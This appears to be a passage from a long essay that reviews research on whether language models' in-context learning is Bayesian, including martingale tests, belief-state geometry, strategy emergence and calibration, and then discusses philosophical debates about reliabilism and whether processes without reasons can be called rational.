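Given the text "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the language model GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", though nobody trained it to complete such lists. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that it does this by inferring what kind of document the text comes from. Biographies, for example, often give a nationality and then an occupation. To predict such documents well, a network has to infer their theme or format, which Xie and colleagues call a *latent concept*. The same ability would let it infer what the examples in a list have in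 common.

On this account, the prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by their probability given the text so far. For example, there might be only two concepts, one in which a nationality follows a name 90% of the time and an occupation 10% of the time, and another in which these figures are reversed. If the concept favoring occupations is nine times as probable at first, the next name has an 18% chance of being followed by a nationality. One example with a nationality multiplies the odds of the concept favoring nationalities by nine, so the two concepts become equally probable and the chance rises to 50%. A second such example raises it to 82%, and neither update requires changing the network's weights.

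Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, a predictor of this kind gives the best possible answer. They assumed that hidden Markov models generated the training documents, that the network had learned the statistics of these documents exactly, and that the examples shared a concept covered in training. They also trained small networks on artificial documents. In-context accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples and depended on the training documents having latent concepts.

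Two of their results fit the theory less well. Larger networks learned better in context even when they predicted the training documents no better than smaller ones. The order of the examples also affected accuracy, though a Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would ignore their order.

### Predictions that should not drift

A sequence is *exchangeable* if its order carries no information, as with repeated tosses of the same coin. A Bayesian who regards a sequence as exchangeable can't learn anything about the coin from tosses she has made up herself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this to test in-context learning. They gave a language model some data, had it generate more, and fed the generated data back to it as if they were real. If the model is Bayesian in this sense, its predictions may change in any single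 run but shouldn't change on average over many runs. Mathematicians call such a sequence of predictions a *martingale*.

The coin counter passes this test. After 7 heads and 3 tails, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. If it generates a head, this rises to 9/13, and if it generates a tail, it falls to 8/13. The average is

2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3,

so nothing has changed. A predictor that moved to 0.8 after its own head and 0.6 after its own tail would average about 0.73. It would have become more confident of heads without seeing a single new toss.

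Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two smaller models. In one experiment, the models were given 50 flips of a fair or biased coin. When they generated 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often didn't. Deviations were more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model tested deviated in at least some settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated when the data were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

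A second check measured uncertainty, which should shrink at a known rate as data accumulate. It shrank too slowly in GPT-3.5 and one of the smaller models, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

The failures on long runs are the least surprising. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% within 25 steps and 63% within 100. Falck and colleagues make the same general point and kept their runs fairly short for that reason.

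A language model that clearly fails the test may still be updating consistently, but on the unsuitable assumption that order matters. Someone who suspects that a device alternates may expect heads next and tails after that, so her predictions will drift even though she follows Bayes' rule perfectly. Language models may make a similar assumption because they learn from text, in which order nearly always matters. The failure would still be a problem for a drug company that used a model to fill in missing patients in a trial, since the result could depend on which patient it filled in first. Passing the test wouldn't prove much, because a program that gives heads a 50% chance whatever happens never drifts.

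Later work found that some of the drift is temporary. *Position* (2025) examined networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction. The spread of their predictions shrank slightly over the first few steps and then stabilised. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more ordinary use. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Such settling is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove that the probabilities have become one.

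### Looking for an ideal observer's beliefs

These tests use only a network's outputs. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked inside small transformers instead. They trained the transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with known rules, so they could calculate what a perfect Bayesian would believe after any sequence.

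One of their illustrations is a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer knows this rule but not where in the cycle the sequence starts. If she sees 0 and then 1, she knows the random digit is next. If she sees 1 and then 0, one of the two was the random digit, but she can't tell which. In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after next must be 0 in the first case, while in the second it has a 75% chance of being 1. An observer who remembered only her prediction for the next digit would lose this information.

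In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states, so each belief consisted of three probabilities and could be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern with detail at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues recorded the network's *activations*, here 64 numbers it calculates at each token, and fitted a linear formula to turn them into the three probabilities. The plotted results closely resembled the predicted fractal.

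A fitted formula can produce patterns that aren't there, so they ran several checks. The formula still worked when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, so this interpretation map, unlike the stone's table, works for new inputs. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the network's design alone.

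Another process generated two random digits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. There are 36 possible beliefs about this process, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between ideal beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in next-digit predictions accounted for only 31%. The network had learned to keep information about later digits, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

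These results concern how predictions change as a network reads its input with its weights fixed, and they come from networks trained entirely on data from the same process that generated that input. A follow-up paper, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), attributes the patterns to a limited form of belief updating by attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens.

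Other studies used several hidden processes at once. Ten independent processes with three states each have 59,049 joint states, too many for a small network to list a probability for each. Because the processes are independent, two numbers per process are enough, or 20 in all. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) concerns this shortcut, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) summarises the finding as one belief per process, each stored in a nearly separate part of the activations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports separate representations even for two processes that influence each other.

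### From toy networks to language models

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* also objects that the original experiments were purely synthetic. They show that small transformers can represent such beliefs, but not that language models do so when they process ordinary text.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this question in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models, trained by other organisations, 20,000 letters generated by a hidden process, such as "F Q V F Q". The models had to infer both the process and its current state from the letters. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off.

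After that, a linear formula could recover the ideal observer's beliefs from the activations. At the best layer, it accounted for 83% to 99% of their variation across 40 processes. Balcells and colleagues then edited the activations to match a different belief. The models' predictions shifted towards what that belief implied, whereas inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than the formula's fit alone, because it shows that the models use something in the part of the activations where the formula finds the beliefs.

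It is less clear that the models use the whole belief. Any belief includes a prediction for the next letter, and that prediction alone could account for the changed outputs. The outputs were also less impressive than the activations. For each of the four kinds of process, the largest Qwen model typically predicted about as well as a program that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results may not hold for other processes.

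There is much less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and similar shapes in the activations of a large pretrained model. Such a shape can appear without any mixture of beliefs if several features each cover a different range of some variable. Only one candidate passed both prediction and intervention tests.

### Memorising or generalising

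So far, this section has covered whether a trained network updates its predictions well as it reads its input. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked how training leads a network to one way of updating rather than another.

In one task, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. Training uses a fixed set of urns. A *memorising* strategy works out which of these urns the balls probably came from, while a *generalising* strategy allows for any mix of colours. Both are Bayesian but start with different priors.

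Suppose the training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. After 7 red balls and 3 white ones, the memorising strategy gives odds of 256 to 1 for the first urn, so it predicts red next with a probability of about 0.80. The generalising strategy, which is the coin counter again, gives 0.67. Memorising is better if the balls come from one of the two training urns. But if they come from a new urn with equal numbers of each colour, the counter's estimate will approach one half, while the memorising strategy will keep favouring one of the training urns, both of which are wrong.

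The other two tasks were to infer a linear relationship from noisy examples and to label items. In all three, networks trained on few versions of the task came to behave like the memorising strategy, and those trained on many behaved more like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalised at first, then shifted towards memorising as training continued.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by treating training itself as a Bayesian comparison of the two strategies. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

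γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK.

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training data. ΔK is the extra penalty for the complexity of memorising, which the researchers estimated from how much the code and data for each strategy could be compressed. They found γ, α and a third number, β, which sets the strength of the penalty, by fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour.

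Early in training, N is small, so the penalty outweighs the evidence and the model favours the simpler strategy. It shifts to memorising later because memorising fits the data better. If α were 0.5, the evidence would grow with the square root of N, so doubling the penalty would quadruple the training needed for the shift. More urns mean more to memorise and so a larger penalty, and the time to the shift did grow faster than the number of urns.

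The account predicted the networks' outputs very well with only three fitted numbers per setting. On average, it accounted for 97% of the variation in the linear task, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the outputs in the urn task, and agreed with 92% of the labels in the third task. It also worked for amounts of training and numbers of tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues hadn't used to fit it.

They acknowledge that two strategies were enough in these tasks but that other tasks may need more. They fitted outputs only on sequences from the training tasks, and the link between compressed file size and what is hard for a transformer is a guess. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) complicates this account by showing that networks in its task ended up with a hybrid of learning from the input and relying on the weights, and that one strategy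 could help another develop instead of only competing with it.

The shift to memorising makes the network better at its training tasks and worse at new ones, so whether it is rational depends on which tasks we have in mind. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly argue that we should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, rather than whether it is. This is sensible, but it makes it easier to call a network Bayesian, because many learning curves can look Bayesian if we assume a preference for simplicity and adjust its strength. The only evidence that the fit isn't just a result of this flexibility is that the Bayesian account also succeeded on conditions left out of the fitting.

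### Asking language models for probabilities

Researchers can also test in-context updating by giving a language model evidence and asking it how probable something is. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did this in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They first checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, a bookmaker can sell it tickets on both for $1.10 in total, although exactly one will pay $1. This resembles the money pump, but it exploits inconsistent beliefs instead of inconsistent preferences.

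Filbry and colleagues then had models play Twenty Questions and classify imaginary proteins. A program generated new names and probabilities for each protein problem, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The models chose experiments, received the results and updated their probabilities. The researchers compared these probabilities with exact Bayesian ones.

The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without first writing out intermediate reasoning steps. Recent reasoning models matched the exact probabilities in the simpler protein problems and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also write and run code, they came close even in problems with no exact formula.

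This doesn't contradict Falck and colleagues, who tested older models' direct predictions. A person may guess badly about frost but get the right answer with a calculator. If a model writes a program that applies Bayes' rule, we should credit the model and program together, because the model's unaided predictions may be no better than before. The protein problems also came with the starting probabilities, and choosing these is often the hardest part of real research.

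Earlier tests without such tools gave mixed results. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models' probabilities correlated moderately with Bayesian ones, but still deviated from them even when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

According to *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude reached conclusions close to those implied by their stated priors and likelihoods. However, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then requires certainty whatever the prior was, so this was an easy test.

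Training can also teach a model to update better in context. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied versions of a small open model that recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and is then told which one the user preferred. One version had extra training on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the flights users preferred.

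The first version chose the same flight as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, the second 69%, and the original model about a third of the time, as expected by chance. Training on the user's actual choices probably worked less well partly because early choices can depend on tastes that nobody could have inferred yet, while the assistant's recommendations show what to conclude from the evidence so far. The measure also favours the first version, because it counts agreement with the assistant that version was trained on.

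The activations of both trained versions contained information about the user's tastes, but the second version used it less. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transferred the first version's beliefs into the second, the second's recommendations improved but remained worse than the first's. A network can therefore fail because it lacks the right information or because it doesn't use the information it has, and it may not be possible to tell which from its choices alone.

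### Calibration

Probabilities can be consistent with each other and still be wrong about the world. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The coin counter that started as if it had seen a million heads is consistent but badly calibrated.

Calibration isn't enough either. The ordinary counter misses the alternating device's pattern but is still well calibrated on it, because it soon assigns heads a probability of about 50% every time, and half the results are heads.

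Kim and colleagues measured calibration in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing its confidence in its answers with how often those answers were right. When it answered directly, the average gap was about 25 percentage points on a short test of academic knowledge and 11 on common-sense questions. They then trained the model to make its first probabilities match the ones it would later settle on. With this training and five of its ordinary answers in the prompt, the gaps fell to 16 and 7 points. With the same five answers but no extra training, the gap on common-sense questions rose to 20.

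When the model answered the common-sense questions repeatedly with no ordinary answers in the prompt, the answer it settled on was right only 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered directly. These figures are for one small model on multiple-choice tests, and larger models may do better or worse.

### Predicting text and predicting the world

Shai and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". This is nearly true by design in their experiments, where the only thing to understand is the hidden process that generates the sequence. In ordinary text, the reality behind a token includes the writer, her mistakes and her reasons for writing.

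In a hypothetical forum, gardeners post truthfully about their dahlias, but mostly after losing them. On September nights when a sensor reads "frost", there is frost 31% of the time, but 90% of the posts about such nights report blackened plants. A language model that gives "blackened" a probability of 90% matches the frequency in the posts exactly, but a gardener who took this as the chance of frost would overestimate it by a factor of about three.

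The forum carries information about frost, and a model could use it to forecast the weather if it allowed for who posts and when. Low error on text doesn't show that the model does this. A match between its activations and the beliefs of an ideal reader doesn't show it either, because an ideal reader of this forum would also expect to read about blackened dahlias.

Testing whether a model's predictions match the world requires events whose outcomes nobody has written about yet. Filbry and colleagues asked models about future political, economic and technological events, but checked only whether the answers were consistent with one another. Measuring calibration on the same questions would require recording the probabilities, waiting for the outcomes, and counting, for example, how many of the events given a 70% probability happened.

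## Can something be rational without having reasons?

We could measure how reliable a language model's forecasts are by counting how many come true, but that wouldn't tell us whether the model has reasons for them. Philosophers disagree about how much having reasons matters. The established theory closest to the proposal about rational processes is *process reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Neither requires reasons, so objections to process reliabilism often apply to the proposal too.

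### Judging a belief by its history

Goldman (1979) argues in *What Is Justified Belief?* that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. In one of his examples, a bogus logician teaches Humperdink that any statement with at least 40 alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink then comes across such a statement, with "I exist" as its seventh alternative. Nobody can believe this statement and be wrong, because a person must exist to believe anything. But Humperdink doesn't notice this and believes the statement only because of the bogus rule, so his belief isn't justified.

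The processes that justify beliefs, such as perception, memory and good reasoning, all seem to produce mostly true beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false ones. Degrees of justification follow the same pattern. Someone who clearly sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing that it is one than someone who glimpses it in the distance, and she is also less likely to be wrong.

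Good reasoning can lead to false conclusions if it starts from false premises. Goldman therefore judges reasoning by its *conditional reliability*, the share of true conclusions it yields when its premises are true. He also requires the premises to be justified, so a belief's justification depends on its whole history in the person's mind. Someone who learned Lincoln's birth date from a good source may still be justified in believing it, even if she has forgotten the source and can give no reason for her belief.

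Goldman counts only processes inside the believer's nervous system toward justification, because he thinks it depends on how well she handles the information that reaches her. The proposal applies a similar standard to plant lineages and other things his theory leaves out.

### Reliable for no known reason

In 1980, the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant. Norman has no evidence for or against clairvoyance, his own or anyone else's. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, process reliabilism seems to imply that this belief is justified, while BonJour thought that intuitively it isn't.

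Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is in a similar position. A surgeon has secretly put a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. He has no idea why he has these beliefs and has never checked them against a thermometer. Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows what the temperature is.

BonJour is an *internalist* about justification, by which he means that everything that justifies a person's belief must be accessible to her mind (definition quoted in Hauptli, 2013, *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*). Reliabilists may define justification differently, but BonJour insists that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion" (quoted in The Information Philosopher, *Laurence BonJour*).

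Goldman later suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they think reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which many people list as unreliable, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even after hearing that his power works. This may explain their reaction, but it makes the verdict depend on who is judging. If surgeons fitted thousands of people with devices like Truetemp's and everyone learned to trust the devices, Truetemp's beliefs would start to count as justified even though nothing in his head had changed.

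Jack Lyons instead adds a condition for beliefs that don't come from inference. They must come from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Norman's power sounds more like the result of an accident or a prank, but on this view the same power could justify beliefs in a species that had evolved it and learned to use it. This seems reasonable, since people relied on their eyes long before anyone knew how eyes work.

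Another reply is that Norman's belief starts out justified but something *defeats* it. Suppose Alice sees a red vase and a friend tells her, wrongly, that it is a white vase under red lights. Her belief that it is red seems to lose its justification, although it came from good eyesight. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) rejects several other replies and favours a version of this one. But no one has told Norman anything like this, so anyone who takes this view has to explain what defeats his belief.

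Norman could easily get a reason to trust his power by writing down his beliefs about the President for a month and comparing them with the news. But the comparison must be able to show that his power is unreliable, if it is. Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who sees that her fuel gauge reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If the gauge is reliable, each step uses a reliable process, but her method would never have revealed a faulty gauge.

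### Reasoning well in a deceptive world

Unlike Norman, who is reliable but has no reasons, the thinker in the *new evil demon problem* has reasons but isn't reliable. A demon gives her experiences exactly like ours, but in her world they are all false, so her way of forming beliefs nearly always leads to false ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* distinguishes Descartes's problem of how we can know that we are not in her position from the new problem of whether her beliefs are justified. It seems implausible that they aren't, because she has the same experiences as we do and reasons from them equally well. The philosopher Ernest Sosa describes cases like Norman's as, in a sense, the mirror image of hers.

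Some reliabilists reply that her perception is reliable in our world, or in conditions normal for perception. Others accept that her beliefs are unjustified but add that she isn't to blame for them, or that her reasoning would still lead to truths if she started from truths.

Goldman considered a benevolent demon who makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable. He wasn't sure whether wishful thinking would then justify beliefs. It wouldn't if only reliability in our world counts, but he pointed out that our world might contain such a demon who hasn't acted yet.

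A plant population can also be in the deceived thinker's position. Suppose one type leaves eight offspring per plant in a wet year and two in a dry one, while another does the reverse. The two types start in equal numbers and the first year is wet, so the population grows fivefold and the first type's share rises to 80%. An experimenter makes the next year dry. The population grows only 3.2-fold (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8), and the shares return to one half. She repeats this two-year cycle indefinitely.

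Selection changes the two types' shares of the population exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probabilities of two hypotheses, one that 80% of years are wet and the other that 20% are. But the population grows by an average factor of √(5 × 3.2) = 4 a year, whereas it would grow fivefold every year if someone resowed the two types in equal numbers each year.

Whether selection is less rational in the experimenter's garden than elsewhere depends on what "rational" means. If it means succeeding at matching the world, selection is less rational there, because the population does worse by responding to the weather than it would by ignoring it. If it means responding well to the evidence, given the hypotheses available, selection is just as rational there as elsewhere. People who call the deceived thinker rational mean that she responds well to her evidence, whereas the conditions for tracking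 require success. The proposal therefore departs from ordinary usage even where Bayes' rule describes a process exactly.

### Parrots, thermometers and toddlers

Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, objects to extreme forms of reliabilism. A parrot might learn to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red, and a thermometer's needle moves when the temperature falls below 70 degrees. A person who reports the same things may be no more reliable, but she understands her reports because she can tell what follows from them and what would be evidence for them. Brandom thinks that without this ability there is no belief at all, so the parrot has no belief to justify.

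Suppose a toddler clearly says, "The house is on fire." He doesn't know what would be evidence for this or what would be incompatible with it, so Brandom denies that he is claiming anything. His seven-year-old sister knows that a kitchen full of smoke would support the claim and that the family should leave if it is true. When she says the same words, she commits herself to the claim, and others can ask what entitles her to it.

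Brandom thinks that someone who can generally give and assess reasons may know some things without having a reason for them. He thinks extreme reliabilists wrongly infer from such cases that reasons never matter. He also accepts that we should judge a way of justifying beliefs by its reliability, because any successful criticism of it must show that it isn't likely to lead to truths.

Brandom allows that animals without language can have states that resemble beliefs, which he writes as "beliefs*". When these states are correct and come from a reliable process, he calls them "knowledge*". He thinks the only account we can give of them is a reliabilist one.

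The objection is weaker against the proposal than against extreme reliabilism, because the proposal doesn't attribute beliefs to a plant lineage. But it still counts against saying that the loosestrife lineage has *concluded* that winter comes at a certain time. If the gardener concludes that winter is close, she can also order firewood, warn her neighbour, and change her mind if she finds she misread the calendar, whereas the lineage's information about winter affects only what its plants do.

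### Reasons that nobody represents

As Rouse explains in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that organisms have reasons for what they do even if they can't represent those reasons to themselves or anyone else. On this view, there is a reason why loosestrife flowers in July, even though no plant could state it.

Rouse agrees that organisms succeed or fail by a standard that isn't arbitrary, since their lineages either continue or die out. But he doesn't think this settles what their reasons are. A prairie dog may dive into its hole when a child's kite casts a shadow. Robert Cummins says it has mistakenly identified a predator. John Haugeland replies that we could equally say it is easily spooked, in which case it hasn't misidentified anything. Selection doesn't determine which description is right, because it depends only on whether enough prairie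 dogs survive.

We can ask the gardener whether she covered her dahlias because of frost or because her sensor indicated frost. Her answer may be wrong, but what she does when she learns that the sensor is broken can also show which it was. A prairie dog that learned to ignore kites would provide similar evidence. Rouse's objection is therefore weaker against flexible responses than against rigid ones.

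### Reasons of the animal's own

Fred Dretske looked for reasons that belong to the individual animal. His *minimal rationality* requires an animal to act because of what it thinks, whether or not its reason is a good one. In one example, a bird eats a monarch butterfly, becomes sick and afterwards avoids butterflies that look the same. When it avoids a harmless butterfly with similar markings, it makes a mistake but still acts for a reason, because its own experience has linked what it sees to what it does.

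For Dretske, evolution can't provide reasons of this kind. A moth that dives when it hears a bat may be responding just as usefully as a bird that has learned to avoid a butterfly, but it has this reflex because of its ancestors' success, not because of anything it has learned. The distinction makes a practical difference, even if learning is just another kind of history. Unlike a moth with a fixed reflex, which will go on diving, the bird may learn to eat the butterfly again.

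*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* sets a stricter standard, under which an agent acts for a reason only if it is aware of the reason as a reason and this awareness helps to cause the action. If an animal cares only about the outcome, its apparent concern with rationality is "entirely nature's doing". This standard would exclude the bird as well as the moth, and perhaps much of what people do without thinking.

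Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, takes a position in between. She argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", with reasons for action that they can use only in certain contexts. The reasons are the animal's own if it can make mistakes and if what it does depends on several of its states together. Unlike the seven-year-old, it need not be able to use them in every other inference. In one experiment, a chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, and another chimpanzee received that dish. She kept pointing to the larger amount, but when numerals replaced the sweets, she could point to the smaller number and get the larger amount for herself.

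Rolla thinks an animal can act rationally without reasons, and points out that Hurley's account still ties rationality to them. *Rationality and metacognition in non-human animals* (Proust, 2006) also does without reasons but requires cognition. As a first attempt, Proust defines rationality as a property of control systems that stay viable mainly by cognition, which stores what they need for future encounters. Bacteria and bodily cells stay alive without cognition, so they don't qualify. Proust also holds that an animal can follow a bad strategy without being irrational. Rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets they had come to dislike followed a bad strategy, but in her view a rat that would have stopped after a few bad pellets is still rational in a wider sense.

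### Styles of rationality and irrational perception

In "Styles of Rationality", Ruth Millikan looks for abilities that go beyond reflexes and conditioning. One, which many animals may have, is trying out possible actions in perception before acting, as a squirrel may do when it studies a bird feeder from several places before it jumps. Another, perhaps unique to humans, is collecting facts that have no immediate use and checking them for contradictions. About twenty years later, in "Reply to Alison Springle", Millikan wrote that she would have to think again about whether animals are rational, and that it would be important not to let this become "a verbal issue".

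All these views concern what an animal does or believes, but in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), Susanna Siegel argues that even the way things look to someone can be rational or irrational. In her best-known example, Jill believes, without good reason, that Jack is angry with her. The belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, and she takes how he looks as further evidence. If her experience simply gave her a reason, she would now be better justified than before, although she has learned nothing from his face. Siegel concludes that the experience itself can be irrational, and that it then gives less support to the belief.

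Jill can't choose how Jack's face looks to her, but her experience could still be irrational. People can't choose most of their beliefs either, and we still criticise those. If Siegel is right, rationality doesn't require deliberate reasoning, though it may still require a mind with beliefs, fears and wishes that can affect perception.

Going by the views described here, none of these philosophers assessed all three of natural selection, instincts and learned habits, so the table shows what each view seems to imply.

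| View | Natural selection | An instinct | A learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman | Has no beliefs to justify | Justifies the beliefs it produces, if it is reliable | Justifies the beliefs it produces, if it is reliable |
| Brandom | Gives and assesses no reasons | Is at most a reliable response | Is at most a reliable response, unless the creature can give and assess reasons |
| Dennett | Produces reasons that nobody represents | Has a reason, which the animal need not know | Has a reason, which a person may also be able to state |
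| Dretske | Gives no individual a reason of its own | Can be useful but isn't done for a reason | Can be done for a reason, good or bad |
| Millikan | Gives mechanisms their purposes but tries out nothing in thought | Is not enough for rationality if it is only a reflex | Is not enough if it is only conditioning |
| Siegel | Has no perceptions to assess | Is open to criticism only where beliefs, fears or wishes affect what the animal perceives | Can be irrational if it is a habit of seeing things as one fears they are |

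Only Dennett connects natural selection itself with reasons, and even he places those reasons in the organisms that selection produces. Connecting learned habits with reasons has more support, because a habit can belong to an animal whose own experience changed the habit and may change it again.

### What does the word "rational" add?

In ordinary use, "rational" doesn't mean "accurate", since a lucky guess can be accurate without being rational. It doesn't mean "reliable" either, if people are right about Norman and the deceived thinker.

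"Adaptive" is not a good substitute for "rational" either. DiDomenico (2014), in *Teleofunctionalism and the Normativity of Practical Rationality*, discusses two arguments by Timothy Schroeder against deriving the standards of rationality from natural selection. The first uses Donald Davidson's story in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of him. The copy has no evolutionary history, but it seems able to act rationally or irrationally. The second is that natural selection could have made people sometimes have sex with fertile partners regardless of the social, emotional and moral consequences, but that would not make doing so reasonable.

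DiDomenico replies that selection favoured the capacity to recognise and weigh reasons, and that this is why people ought to use it. The reasons can come from learning, society or a person's circumstances. This answers the argument about sex fairly well, since someone can use an evolved capacity to reject an evolved urge. But it doesn't help the proposal, because a plant lineage has no such capacity.

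These differences show that the word "rational" has a distinct use in ordinary language, but not that it keeps this use in the proposal, which drops the requirement of having reasons. For example, "natural selection was rational about the Swedish climate" could be replaced with "the climate changed the plants' flowering dates in a way that improved their reproduction". The replacement is longer but predicts exactly the same flowering dates.

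The shorter sentence does suggest that selection and the gardener have something in common. The similarity is worth investigating, because a change in the shares of two types of seed can follow the same equation as a change in the gardener's beliefs. But we can say that both processes respond to evidence, and how well, without calling either of them rational.

### Evaluating, advising and blaming

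People use the word "rational" to evaluate, to advise and to blame, and part of the disagreement about Norman comes from confusing these uses. If the gardener's sensor often fails in fog, we can evaluate it as unreliable in fog and advise her not to rely on it then. If she knew about the fault and ignored it, we can blame her for losing the dahlias. It would be silly to advise or blame the sensor, but it still makes sense to evaluate it.

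"Believe what reliable processes tell you" may be a good standard for evaluating Norman, but it's poor advice to him, because he can't tell that his clairvoyance is reliable. "Check a new source of beliefs before you trust it" is better advice, though it would sometimes make him slower to reach the truth. The deceived thinker has followed all the good advice available to her, so we shouldn't blame her even if we judge her way of forming beliefs unreliable.

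This distinction weakens BonJour's objection without refuting it. Zalabardo argues in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* that BonJour's case against reliabilism and similar theories depends on a "highly questionable conception of epistemic rationality and responsibility". Wallis thinks, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, that BonJour's case wrongly assumes we can easily separate a person's point of view from the processes in her mind. An internalist can answer that it is legitimate to judge a person's beliefs by the standards she could have followed, even when nobody wants to blame her. Natural selection can't be evaluated this way because it can't follow a standard.

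### Should we keep the word?

The best reason to apply "rational" to processes without reasons is that requiring reasons may also exclude a lot of human thought. Proust describes two routes by which the brain can start an action. One allows planning and reports in words, while the other responds quickly to the prospect of reward or punishment. Someone who acts through the quick route may not notice that she has acted, or may invent a deliberate reason afterwards. If she acts well, the invented reason can't be what made her action good. Proust also thinks that people ordinarily talk about beliefs and desires mainly to justify actions to others, and that this talk is only partly connected with what controls those actions.

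The best reason against using "rational" in the wider sense is that the word leads people to expect more than the process can do. If someone calls the gardener rational, we expect her to listen to an objection, apply what she knows in a new situation and notice when two of her beliefs conflict. It would be a mistake to expect any of this from a lineage or a thermometer. The wider use also obscures the difference between responding well to evidence and succeeding, which the example of the deceived population showed.

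The first argument seems stronger for a learned habit or a way of seeing, since the animal or person can often correct it and we already criticise people for such things. The second seems stronger for natural selection. Calling natural selection rational in conversation does little harm if everyone knows what the speaker means, but the speaker will usually have to explain the word using terms such as "reliable" and "responds to evidence", and could have used those terms from the start.
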